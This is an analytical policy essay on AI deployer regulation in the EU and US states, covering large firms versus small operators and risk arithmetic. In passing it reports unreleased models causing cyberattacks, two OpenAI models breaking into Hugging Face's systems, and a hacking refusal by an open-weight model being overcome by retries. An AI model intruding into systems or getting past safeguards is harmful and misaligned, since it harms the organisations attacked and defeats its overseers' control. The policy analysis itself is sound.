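# Do rules on AI deployers work if they bind large firms and small operators evade them?

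## What rules on AI deployers ask, and who falls outside them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and taking actions through software tools, with little human supervision. It can search databases, send emails, edit files or make payments, and it changes its plan as results come back. Businesses use agents to answer customers, screen job applicants, write software and process invoices. Lawmakers in Europe and some American states have placed duties on organisations that deploy AI systems for such purposes, separate from the duties on the companies that build them. A regulator can enforce these duties fairly easily against a bank, but it can do much less against an unknown operator with a rented server. People who work on AI policy disagree about how far that gap undermines the rules.

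### One agent, three operators

Suppose three parties run the same software agent, which reads incoming documents, looks up records, writes messages and triggers payments. A bank uses it to assess loan applications. A shop with five staff uses it to answer customers and, when hiring, to rank CVs. An anonymous individual uses it to send convincing false invoices to thousands of companies.

All three are deployers, meaning the person or organisation that puts an agent to use. The developer is the company that built the underlying model. EU law uses "provider" where most people would say "developer". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an agent is built on another company's model, EU law regulates both the model and the agent, with separate duties for the model's provider, the agent's provider and the deployer. One firm can hold several of these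 roles. A bank that assembles its own agent, for example, is both its provider and its deployer.

The bank and the shop probably pay for a finished product. The individual may prefer an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Their agent is then also likely to be self-hosted, meaning it runs on machines the operator owns or rents and not as a company's product. Self-hosting alone does not hide an agent, because the agent may still send every request to a commercial model, and the company behind that model can keep a record or close the account. If the parameters are on the operator's own machine, no model company can do either.

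The shop and the individual are both small operators, which here means individuals, small businesses and criminal groups whose agents regulators cannot easily see or sanction. They have little else in common, and much of the difficulty with deployer rules comes from treating them as one problem.

### What the EU requires of a deployer

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has one of the most detailed sets of deployer duties. It doesn't define an agent, but agents fit its definition of an AI system as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments (European Commission, *Article 3*).

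The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties. A deployer must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must monitor how the system runs and keep the automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities. Serious incidents are those involving a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights. Deployers must also tell people when the system helps make decisions about them, and employers must inform their workers before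 using such a system in the workplace.

Much of this is familiar to the bank. Article 26 lets financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them, and they can store the logs with the records that financial law requires them to keep. The shop has no such systems in place. Even much bigger companies struggle with this. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, most mid-sized companies have record-keeping policies but often cannot prove that the policies cover the AI systems in question.

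All of these duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on how it is used. Nannini and colleagues classify agents that judge creditworthiness or screen job applicants as high-risk, while those that handle customer service, marketing or coding mostly face lighter transparency rules. The shop's agent is high-risk when it ranks CVs but not when it answers questions about deliveries. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) similarly conclude in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk.

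The EU AI Act does not list sending false invoices among its high-risk uses, and it does not address the fraud at the level of the agent either. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) points out that only providers of models must address the risk of malicious misuse, while providers of agents face general cybersecurity requirements. Article 26 is aimed at careless or unfair use by organisations that operate openly. It would not catch the fraudster even if their name and address were on file, so criminal law has to deal with them.

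As of December 2026, Article 26 does not yet bind anyone. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a law postponing them entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which would include the bank's loan agent and the shop's CV ranking, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products. The preamble to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The regulation also softens a duty that already applied to every deployer, large or small. Deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure it.

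### American states, and rules on developers

Colorado's and California's rules on automated decisions start to apply on 1 January 2027. They can cover an agent that assesses loans or ranks applicants, though they are not written specifically for agents.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to any person doing business in the state whose technology materially influences a decision about someone's job, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education or public benefits. The deployer must give notice beforehand. If the decision goes against the person, the deployer must explain within thirty days what part the technology played. On request, it must also offer a way to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, a review by a human with power to overturn the result. It must keep records for three years. According to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended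 AI law means for banks* (2026), a bank must show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or an account. The bank can use a notice under the federal credit statutes as its Colorado notice if its content is sufficient.

California's rules overlap substantially with Colorado's but have size thresholds. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they cover a business that has roughly $28 million or more in annual revenue, processes the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado has no size test and includes non-profits. For California's rules to apply, the technology must also "substantially replace" human judgement, so a system is out of scope if a manager properly reviews the agent's ranking before choosing. In Colorado the same ranking would probably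 still count as a material influence.

Colorado's 1 January deadline may not hold. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement is suspended because the AI company xAI sued over the predecessor law. Zweifel-Keegan, writing six weeks later, treats the deadline as still in force, which seems the safer reading. Mills also reports that a Connecticut law began to apply on 1 October 2026, with a narrow requirement that employers disclose in layoff notices whether AI played a part.

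California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, regulates developers rather than deployers. It places its heaviest duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, on companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Very few companies meet both tests, and all of them are easy to find. Nothing in the law depends on who later runs an agent on the model or for what purpose. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to those who offer a generative service to the public in China, but not to organisations that only use the technology internally.

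The EU has no general size exemption for deployers, but it gives smaller firms various kinds of relief. In 2026 it extended some of that relief to larger firms called "small mid-caps". By the definitions in a Council of the EU (2025) document, a small or medium-sized firm has under 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. Small mid-caps are firms above that size with fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

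### Exempt, unnoticed or defiant

The shop's legal duties depend on which state it is in. In California it falls below all three thresholds, so it is legally exempt. In Colorado it owes the rejected applicant the same notice, explanation and chance of human review as a national employer would. It will quite likely provide none of them and go unnoticed.

Many others are exempt by law. The EU's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI in a personal, non-professional activity. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, which reproduces the Act's scope as amended, shows that open-source systems are also exempt unless someone markets or uses them for a high-risk purpose or one subject to the Act's bans or transparency rules. More inspectors would not change this. Only a legislature can extend the rules to exempt users, and it may have decent reasons not to, such as the cost to new businesses.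 It can also regulate the supplier instead of the user. The EU partly does this in its new ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, which EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Council statement, dates to December 2026. Providers must build in reasonable safeguards, while a private person who misuses the system at home is not a "deployer" and is liable, if at all, under criminal law.

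The problem with the shop in Colorado is detecting a breach. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), only the attorney general can enforce the act, individuals gain no new right to sue, and until 2030 a business that can fix the problem gets sixty days to do so before any action. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, quotes the attorney general's office as planning to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw complains that this promise does not bind the office, but it is a fair forecast of how the office will treat a five-person business. The breach also tends to go undetected because an applicant who never received a notice has no reason to suspect that software ranked the CVs. Larger fines would do little,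 since the owner may not know that the rule exists. Simple instructions would help more, as would products that keep the logs and send the notices by default, and a way for complaints or records to reach the regulator.

Neither remedy would stop the individual with the false invoices, who knows that fraud is illegal and has planned accordingly. Nor would either stop someone who sells the banned sexual images. That person is a deployer under the AI Act, even from outside the EU if the output is used inside it, but will ignore the ban. Stopping these operators requires investigators who can identify them and courts that can punish them, or cutting off the services they need. The intermediaries that supply those services include model providers, cloud hosts, banks and mailbox providers.

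These distinctions affect how to read compliance figures. If Colorado adopted California's thresholds, thousands of unnoticed breaches would become lawful exemptions, and the measured rate of compliance would rise even if no one changed how they use agents.

### Size, visibility and coverage

Large firms are easier to regulate because they have assets a court can seize, offices an inspector can visit, and a reputation that a public finding would damage. They also keep records, because tax, employment and financial law already require them to. An agency with a small staff gets more from one case against such a firm than from a hundred against shops.

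The link is weaker than it looks, though, and depends on what one measures. Goldman and Miers, in an essay on size thresholds in internet law, note that listed companies publish audited revenue, whereas most usage figures are neither published nor audited. They also warn that headcount is a poor guide for internet services, which can grow without hiring. That warning applies even more to AI agents, because one person can run a great many of them, so an operator with very few staff and little revenue may still have a lot of activity. Thresholds also encourage firms to avoid them. Goldman and Miers expect firms near a threshold to split into subsidiaries, outsource work or sell themselves to a bigger company.

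Coverage is the share of agent activity carried out by, or through, firms that a rule reaches in practice. If Colorado's law applies to a shop but nobody checks that it complies, the shop is not covered directly. Its activity can still count if its agent runs on a large vendor's product and the vendor is required to keep the logs. Displacement is the movement of activity from regulated firms or products to unregulated ones because of the rule, as when the shop replaces the vendor's product with a self-hosted agent to avoid the paperwork. In a hypothetical case where coverage starts at 90 per cent and a tenth of the covered activity moves away, coverage falls to 81 per cent and the uncovered share nearly doubles, from 10 to 19 per cent.

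However, coverage measures how much activity the rules reach, and people want the rules to reduce harm. An hour of activity by the fraudster's agent affects coverage as much as an hour by the bank's, but it does far more harm. Some hold that binding large firms is enough because most agent activity runs through them. Others expect the worst harm from the operators who remain outside the rules, and a third camp would make large firms police the small operators who depend on them. They disagree about how much of the possible harm lies outside the rules' reach and whether anyone is in a position to stop it there.

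## The case that binding large firms is enough

The idea that law works on large organisations and fails on small ones is much older than AI agents. Swire (1998), in *Of Elephants, Mice, and Privacy*, divided potential lawbreakers on the internet into elephants and mice. Swire (2005), in *Elephants and mice revisited*, restates the idea, describing elephants as large companies with major operations in a country. They are powerful and thick-skinned, but they cannot hide, so they will probably have to comply with whatever the legislature enacts. There is usually more than one mouse, and each is hard to stop because it is small and mobile. A pornography site that loses its server, for example, can reopen on another the same day or move abroad.

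The bank from the earlier example is clearly an elephant, and the individual sending false invoices is a mouse. The shop is neither. It is small, but it has premises, a tax number and a sign over the door, so an inspector could find it in a morning. It escapes because nobody thinks it is worth inspecting.

Swire meant the metaphor of elephants (large firms) and mice (small operators) to describe where law takes effect. The metaphor alone does not show that regulating large firms is enough. That also depends on whether what small operators do is minor or tolerable.

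### Law that some people evade

*Against Cyberanarchy*, a paper by Goldsmith also published in 1998, argued for tolerating some evasion. It answered writers who thought states could not regulate the internet, partly because anyone could move content to a foreign server or disguise its origin. Goldsmith accepted much of this. A state can generally enforce its laws only against people with a presence or assets on its territory, people against whom a foreign court will enforce the state's judgments, and people it can extradite. Most internet users abroad fall into none of these groups.

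But the state can act on people and property at home. It can punish local users who obtain illegal material, make local internet providers screen what they carry, or regulate the hardware and software that receives it. Each measure makes it harder or more expensive to get such material from an evader abroad. Goldsmith concluded that "regulation need not be perfect to be effective". It is effective if it makes an activity difficult or expensive enough to bring it under acceptable control.

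One of Goldsmith's cases shows how far pressure on a single large firm can reach. In December 1995 the Bavarian Justice Ministry threatened to prosecute CompuServe, an online service with offices, staff and servers in Germany, for carrying discussion groups that broke German pornography law. CompuServe could not block the groups for Germans alone, so it blocked them for all its customers worldwide. The sceptics cited this case as a warning about one country's law spilling over into others, but the ministry also changed what a very large number of people could read without having to identify any of them.

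The same reasoning applies quite well to an honest business with an AI agent. To escape a record-keeping duty, it would have to give up a vendor's product, set up and maintain a self-hosted agent, and risk a fine. Keeping the records would cost most businesses less. A fraudster has less reason to comply, because the gains from fraud are large and a record-keeping duty adds almost nothing to the penalties they already risk.

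Goldsmith leaves the regulator to decide what counts as acceptable control. A regulator might be satisfied if nine in ten rejected borrowers got a proper explanation, but would be unlikely to accept stopping only nine in ten attempts to shut down a hospital.

### Where a small staff can do most

Enforcement agencies are small, which is a practical reason to start with large firms. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office, which supervises the providers of general-purpose models, has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of its evaluation unit at 36. That is enough people to question every major model company, but too few to inspect the shops of one large city. The office sent its first formal requests for information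 on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Enforcement against deployers is further behind. It depends largely on national authorities, and *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites a European Parliament briefing on their progress. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact. If these authorities start late and understaffed, they will have to choose their cases, and national employers are the obvious ones to start with.

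Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that officials' time, attention and technical competence would be scarce even with unlimited money, and that rules with a high size threshold direct them to where they matter most. One proposal would draw on industry's competence through a self-regulatory organisation that binds all developers of the most advanced models. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that the US executive branch is considering such an organisation. The organisation's rules would have the force of law, and a firm could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would capture such a body. Supervising a handful of firms with similar interests takes few resources, but those firms can also easily organise against their supervisor.

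A regulator with few inspectors has good reason to send the first ones to large firms. The case for sending all of them there is weaker, because once the large firms mostly comply, another inspector may achieve more by following up complaints about small ones.

### Duties passed on by contract

A rule on large firms can also reach customers whom no inspector visits. Goldsmith described how the operator of an online network can require members to accept its terms before they join, and can punish violations by expelling the member or drawing on a deposit. A vendor of AI agents can do the same. It can forbid certain uses, require that a person review each rejection, and keep the logs itself. In the EU such terms can gain legal force, because Article 26 obliges the deployer of a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions.

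The vendor does this to protect itself, even if no law requires it to police anyone. Three providers handle roughly 88 per cent of the requests that US enterprises' own software sends to hosted models, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), so a few standard contracts could affect many businesses. Online shopping offers some precedent. In 1998 Swire expected frequent disputes over which country's consumer law governed a sale. By 2005 very few had reached a court, and Swire credited self-regulation and similar private arrangements.

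Contracts bind only those who agree to them, a limit Goldsmith also noted. An applicant whom the shop's agent rejects is not a party to the vendor's contract with the shop and usually cannot enforce it. The vendor also gains little by checking on a customer who pays on time. Contracts therefore work best for duties that the vendor can build into the product, such as logs and automatic notices, and less well for duties that depend on the customer's conduct, such as rereading the CVs before turning someone down.

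### The most capable models

Some supporters of rules on large firms care more about who holds the most powerful systems than about where most activity takes place. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law should single out companies by their own characteristics, rather than by the models they train or how people use those models. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. A covered company would be accountable for its activities as a whole, including security, staff vetting and its own use of its models. They take no position on how heavy the duties should be, and describe a range from simple disclosure to constant inspection like that of nuclear plants.

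Some proponents compare an AI developer to a bank. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, whereas a medicine rarely becomes riskier because of something its manufacturer does after selling it. The law therefore tends to regulate banks as institutions and medicines as products. An AI system with hundreds of millions of users is more like a bank's product, because its safety depends on how the company monitors and updates it.

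Thresholds based on the model have become less effective. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many leading ones at mathematics and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the threshold. Caputo (2025) argues that regulators could once predict roughly what a model would be able to do from the resources used in its initial training, which let them concentrate on a few big companies and spare users. That prediction becomes less reliable as developers get more of their gains from other methods. A threshold based on total research spending is more robust because it counts spending on any method.

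A company might try to avoid the threshold by spreading its spending over subsidiaries, as Goldman and Miers expected of firms near a size limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that the manoeuvre would be obvious because so few companies could attempt it. This seems right for the largest developers, but it would be less reassuring for a rule that covered thousands of medium-sized deployers.

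Legislators have partly adopted this approach. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, counts three states with laws that require safety frameworks for the most advanced AI. California's SB 53 is a hybrid in Ball and Ramakrishnan's terms, because it uses both the computation behind a model and its developer's revenue as criteria.

However, their paper offers little support for deployer rules like Colorado's. They regard rules on use as the more burdensome option, and one that often misses the most worrying risks. They give the example of a Texas bill, HB 1709, under which an employer that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. So "binding large firms is enough" can mean either that rules on banks and national employers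 will prevent most unfair decisions or that rules on a few developers will contain the most dangerous systems, and evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other.

danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the second claim in a blunt form. The danger that concerns danielms is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors until nobody can contain them. The systems that leading companies use internally are far ahead of open-weight models at AI research, danielms argues, and the gap is probably widening. Open-weight models cannot yet work well enough or for long enough to improve themselves, and companies behind the frontier lack the computing power to try. Governments should therefore halt development at the frontier, which does not require banning open-weight models. danielms discloses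 working for a company that serves such models, and so has an interest in this conclusion.

The argument is fairly strong for self-improvement, because the computing power it takes is expensive and hard to hide, but it does not apply to every danger. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. This is compatible with the claim about self-improvement, because a company's internal systems may be well ahead of anything it has released, and attacking a network takes much less computing power than training a new model. In cyber security, then, a rule on the largest developers governs a new capability for perhaps half a year before something similar is available to anyone who can download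 and run it. That delay is still useful because it gives people time to repair software.

Ball and Ramakrishnan write that rules on large developers might be inadequate, though still necessary, if models well behind the frontier became capable enough to help many people build biological weapons. They say they have no very good answer to how governments should then regulate everyone else. They think strict limits on possessing models would threaten personal liberty and would probably fail without close international coordination, so they favour heavy spending on making critical infrastructure harder to attack. On their account, binding large developers is enough only while the worst capabilities stay at the frontier.

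### How much harm would remain

For everyday harms one can estimate what partial coverage achieves. Suppose the harm is additive, meaning that it is the sum of many small losses, such as unexplained loan refusals or misleading answers to customers. Let *c* be coverage, and let *s* be displacement, as a share of the covered activity. Let *e* be the rule's effectiveness, the share of harm it prevents in activity that stays covered. If every unit of activity does the same harm, then the fraction of the original harm that remains is

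c[(1 − s)(1 − e) + s] + (1 − c)

The first term in the square brackets is harm that covered firms still cause despite the rule, and the second is harm from activity that has moved away. The final term, 1 − c, is harm from operators the rule never reached. The expression simplifies to 1 − ce(1 − s).

Suppose a rule covers firms that cause 90 per cent of the harm, prevents 80 per cent of the harm from those that stay covered, and displaces 5 per cent of the covered harm to operators outside it. These numbers are illustrative and not based on data. The rule would prevent roughly two-thirds of the harm and leave about 32 per cent. Of those 32 points, 17 come from firms that are still covered, 10 from operators who were always outside the rule, and fewer than 5 from displacement.

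That breakdown helps the case for concentrating on large firms. If the regulator raised the rule's effectiveness at large firms from 80 to 90 per cent, the remaining harm would fall to 23 per cent. If it instead extended the rule to every small operator, with effectiveness still at 80 per cent and displacement unchanged, the remaining harm would fall to 24 per cent. Improving the rule for large firms would do slightly more good and would surely be easier.

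The result depends on how much activity the rule displaces and what happens to that activity once it moves. A business that leaves a vendor's product may lose the vendor's safeguards and logs. Again only for illustration, the last column below shows the result if displaced activity becomes three times as harmful as it was before the rule.

| Covered activity displaced | Harm remaining, if displaced activity is as harmful as before | Harm remaining, if it becomes three times as harmful |
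|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28% | 28% |
| 5% | 32% | 41% |
| 10% | 35% | 53% |
| 20% | 42% | 78% |
| 30% | 50% | 104% |

If the activity that moves away is as harmful as it was before the rule, the rule still halves the harm when 30 per cent of covered activity moves, and no amount of displacement can make the total harm greater than it would be without the rule. With the higher multiplier, the rule increases harm once displacement reaches just under 30 per cent. The case that binding large firms is enough therefore depends on both how many businesses would leave and what they would use instead.

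This arithmetic does not apply to single-event harm, meaning large-scale harm that one actor can cause by succeeding once. Stopping two-thirds of the people who might start an epidemic could still leave nearly all of the damage, whereas preventing two-thirds of small losses leaves only a third.

### Activity is not harm

The assumption that all activity is equally harmful is hard to defend, even for additive harm. Suppose an hour of agent activity outside the rules does ten times as much harm as an hour inside them. The rules then cover 90 per cent of the activity but only 47 per cent of the harm. With the same effectiveness and displacement as before, 64 per cent of the harm remains, compared with 32 per cent in the simpler calculation.

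A supporter can answer that the rule still prevents as many losses at the bank as before, and that the total is larger because the calculation now gives more weight to fraudsters, whom deployer rules were never going to stop. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that many foreseeable abuses of AI, including identity fraud, are already crimes. On this view, one should judge deployer rules by how well they prevent careless and unfair decisions, and there is no obvious reason why a shop's bad decision should hurt an applicant ten times as much as a bank's.

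This is a fair defence of having the rules, but it gives less support to the claim that they are enough, because it leaves the most harmful activity to criminal law and assumes that criminal law can deal with it. In 2005, Swire noted that the 1998 article had correctly listed most of the internet's legal problems but had missed cybercrime. By then, hackers, virus writers and spammers were among the leading examples of mice. A list of the harms that AI agents do, drawn up this early, could easily have a similar gap.

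### What large firms do with their own models

Rules on deployment can also miss much of what happens inside large firms. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, draw the same lesson from the summer of 2026, when AI companies' experiments with unreleased models, still in development and testing, led to cyberattacks on outside organisations. The evaluation organisation METR had already warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that internal use alone could pose an unacceptable risk, whether because staff misuse a model or because the model acts against its developer's intentions.

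The deployer duties in Europe and Colorado mostly apply to uses such as lending and hiring. A developer that uses its newest agent to write code for the next model can have none of these duties for that work, even if it is the most visible AI company in the world.

Supporters of rules on large firms can accept this objection and ask for better rules, since the companies concerned are large. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a developer that uses a powerful model internally to make money on the financial markets. The danger would depend on the company's other systems, its strategies and its staff as well as on the model, which is one of their reasons for regulating the whole company. One duty they consider would require a developer to disclose how it assesses and monitors its high-stakes internal uses. The objection therefore counts against deployment rules as legislators have written them so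 far, and if anything it strengthens the case for concentrating on the largest developers.

But regulators may not know what is happening inside a company, even one they can easily find. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, 高 reports. The AI Office can now demand documents, but it has to know what to ask for.

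Companies set some of the limits on internal use themselves. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes a commitment by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei acknowledges that this is much shorter than the 60 days or more that the same essay discusses. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel would start a 60-day period only when the company releases the model to the public, according to *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026). He reasons that a company that does not trust a model with the public has even less reason to trust it with building its successor. The change would also help a regulator, who can observe a release date but has to take the company's word for the day training ended. The regulator would still need to see internal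 records to confirm that the company kept the model out of its research.

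## The case that catastrophic risk lies with small operators

A rule that covers most agent activity can prevent most of a harm that adds up over many incidents, but it may do little against a harm that a single event can cause, such as an engineered epidemic. People who think catastrophic risk lies with small operators often accept that large firms run most agents. They reason that one success is enough to cause the harm, that a great many people could attempt it, that rules mostly deter people who would never have tried, and that nobody can recall a model once its weights (its trained parameters) are public.

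### One success is enough

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) sets out the general argument without relying on AI. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of metal, some glass and a battery. Physicists might have kept the secret for a while, but others would have rediscovered it, and no government could have confiscated all the glass. Some people would then have destroyed cities for revenge or money, or just to see what happened, because any large population contains a few people who would do almost anything. Bostrom calls those who would help to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual".

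How many small operators have to succeed to cause a catastrophe depends on the weapon. Bostrom compares two weapons that a semi-skilled team of five could make in a year. If the weapon is one bulky nuclear device, most cities might well survive, although a well-funded terrorist group would become much more dangerous. If it is a pathogen that can kill billions after a single release, one successful team is enough, and civilisation would probably last only a few years under present levels of policing and international cooperation.

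Bostrom treats it as an open question whether a technology will come along that makes mass destruction easy for individuals or small groups, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that none will. He also describes catastrophes that small operators would not cause. Powerful states might have strong reasons to strike first, or millions of ordinary people might each do slight damage that adds up, as with greenhouse gases. Rules that cover the largest actors, or most of the activity, are a sensible response to those dangers. The case that catastrophic risk lies with small operators therefore depends on AI making mass destruction easy for them.

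In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argues that catastrophic risk could come from small operators. People with the skill to make a biological weapon tend to have years of training, a good career and a lot to lose, and they rarely want to kill strangers. A capable model could guide someone who does want to, but who lacks the usual skill and discipline, through the work over weeks or months. Amodei thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as one becomes possible, but he considers the risk serious across millions of people and a few years, because even an extremely rare motive "only has to materialize once".

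### The arithmetic

Suppose that each of N actors has a probability p of causing the catastrophe in a given year, and that their chances are independent. Each actor fails to cause it with probability 1 − p, so all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of N operators independently has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is close to N times p when that product is small. Many operators who are each very unlikely to cause a catastrophe can therefore pose more total risk than a few who are each more likely to.

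In an illustrative case, each of ten large firms has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and each of 100,000 small operators has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. Each large firm is therefore a thousand times as dangerous as each small operator. Even so, the annual risk is about 1.0 per cent from the large firms and 9.5 per cent from the small operators, or about 10.4 per cent from both together. A rule that cut every large firm's risk by 90 per cent would be very successful by the standards of most regulation, but it would lower the total only to about 9.6 per cent. If nothing else changed for a decade, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 67 per cent without the rule and 64 per cent with it.

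If each small operator's p is instead one in a billion, the same rule cuts the total risk by about nine-tenths, from about 1.0 per cent a year to 0.11 per cent.

| Each small operator's chance per year | Total risk without the rule | Total risk with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| 1 in 10 million | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.1% | 0.20% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1.0% | 0.11% |

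The large firms and the rule are the same in each of these rows. The dispute is about what small operators can do, and people who agree on everything else can reach opposite conclusions by assuming different values of p.

We cannot tell from experience so far which row of the table is right. If 100,000 operators ran agents for a year without a catastrophe, we could say with 95 per cent confidence only that p is below about 3 in 100,000, thirty times the highest value in the table. Ruling out a p of one in a million would take about thirty such years, and the technology would have changed long before then. The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply to Bostrom also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubted that small groups were becoming more destructive, because he had yet to see a data series that showed such a trend for guns, germs, hacking or anything similar. That is a fair challenge to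 anyone who treats the trend as obvious, although a pathogen that nobody has yet released would not appear in such a series.

The figure for large firms is no better known. If each of the ten had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, perhaps by losing control of an unreleased model, the total in the first row would be about 18 per cent, and the rule would cut it to about 10 per cent.

### Where independence fails

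The formula treats the operators' chances as independent, which is wrong if they all depend on the same model. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that some freely available model makes an attack feasible. If it does, each small operator has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and otherwise none of them has any chance. Each operator's average chance is still one in a million. But the chance of at least one catastrophe from the 100,000 small operators falls from 9.5 per cent to about 6.3 per cent, while the chance of two or more rises from about 0.5 per cent to 2.6 per cent. The risk also depends much more on the decision to release one model.

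One attack can also make the next more likely. Bostrom expects more people to consider a destructive act after someone has shown that it works. Such imitation raises the expected number of attacks but does not affect the chance of the first. A failed attempt could reduce later risk if it led governments to tighten controls on the materials.

Small operators often depend on large firms, because they rent a large firm's model or download one that it released. Suppose the rule in the first example also made developers add safeguards that halved every small operator's chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk would then fall to about 5 per cent, instead of 9.6 per cent if the rule affected only the firms' own conduct. A rule on the companies that build models might have this effect, unlike a rule on how banks assess loans.

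### Who the rules deter

A regulator could instead extend the rules to all 100,000 small operators, but p is an average, and a few operators may account for most of the risk. Suppose ten of them each have a 1 per cent chance of succeeding at mass murder and the other 99,990 would never attempt it. The group's total risk is then about 9.6 per cent, almost the same as before. A licensing requirement that persuaded 90,000 of the harmless operators to give up their agents would sharply reduce the number of unlicensed operators without changing that risk.

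If the danger is this concentrated, finding five of the ten would roughly halve it without restricting anyone else. But it is hard to know whom to look for. Amodei points out that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bostrom thinks a general defence against the worst technologies would require real-time surveillance of everyone, which is far more intrusive than any deployer rule. For narrower dangers, he suggests measures such as background checks in some laboratories, or limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers.

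Amodei's company, Anthropic, made the same point about deterrence in a July 2026 statement on open-weight models. Some US officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic replied that a ban would do nothing about misuse, "because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". It would mostly take a cheap tool away from people who would have used it for ordinary work.

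### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer can withdraw a closed model because customers reach it only through servers the developer controls, but no company can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

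Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot monitor or ban users, or repair safeguards when someone finds a weakness, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The developer can train the model before release to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often reverse that training easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, sometimes refused a hacking task when AISI tested it, but a few repeat attempts were enough to get past the refusal.

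Anthropic does not conclude that governments should ban open-weight models. In the company's statement, Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He ranks misuse second, behind the risk that authoritarian governments use powerful AI for military superiority or repression. That risk is the same whether or not anyone can download the weights. He wants mandatory safety tests to reduce misuse, applied before release to all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

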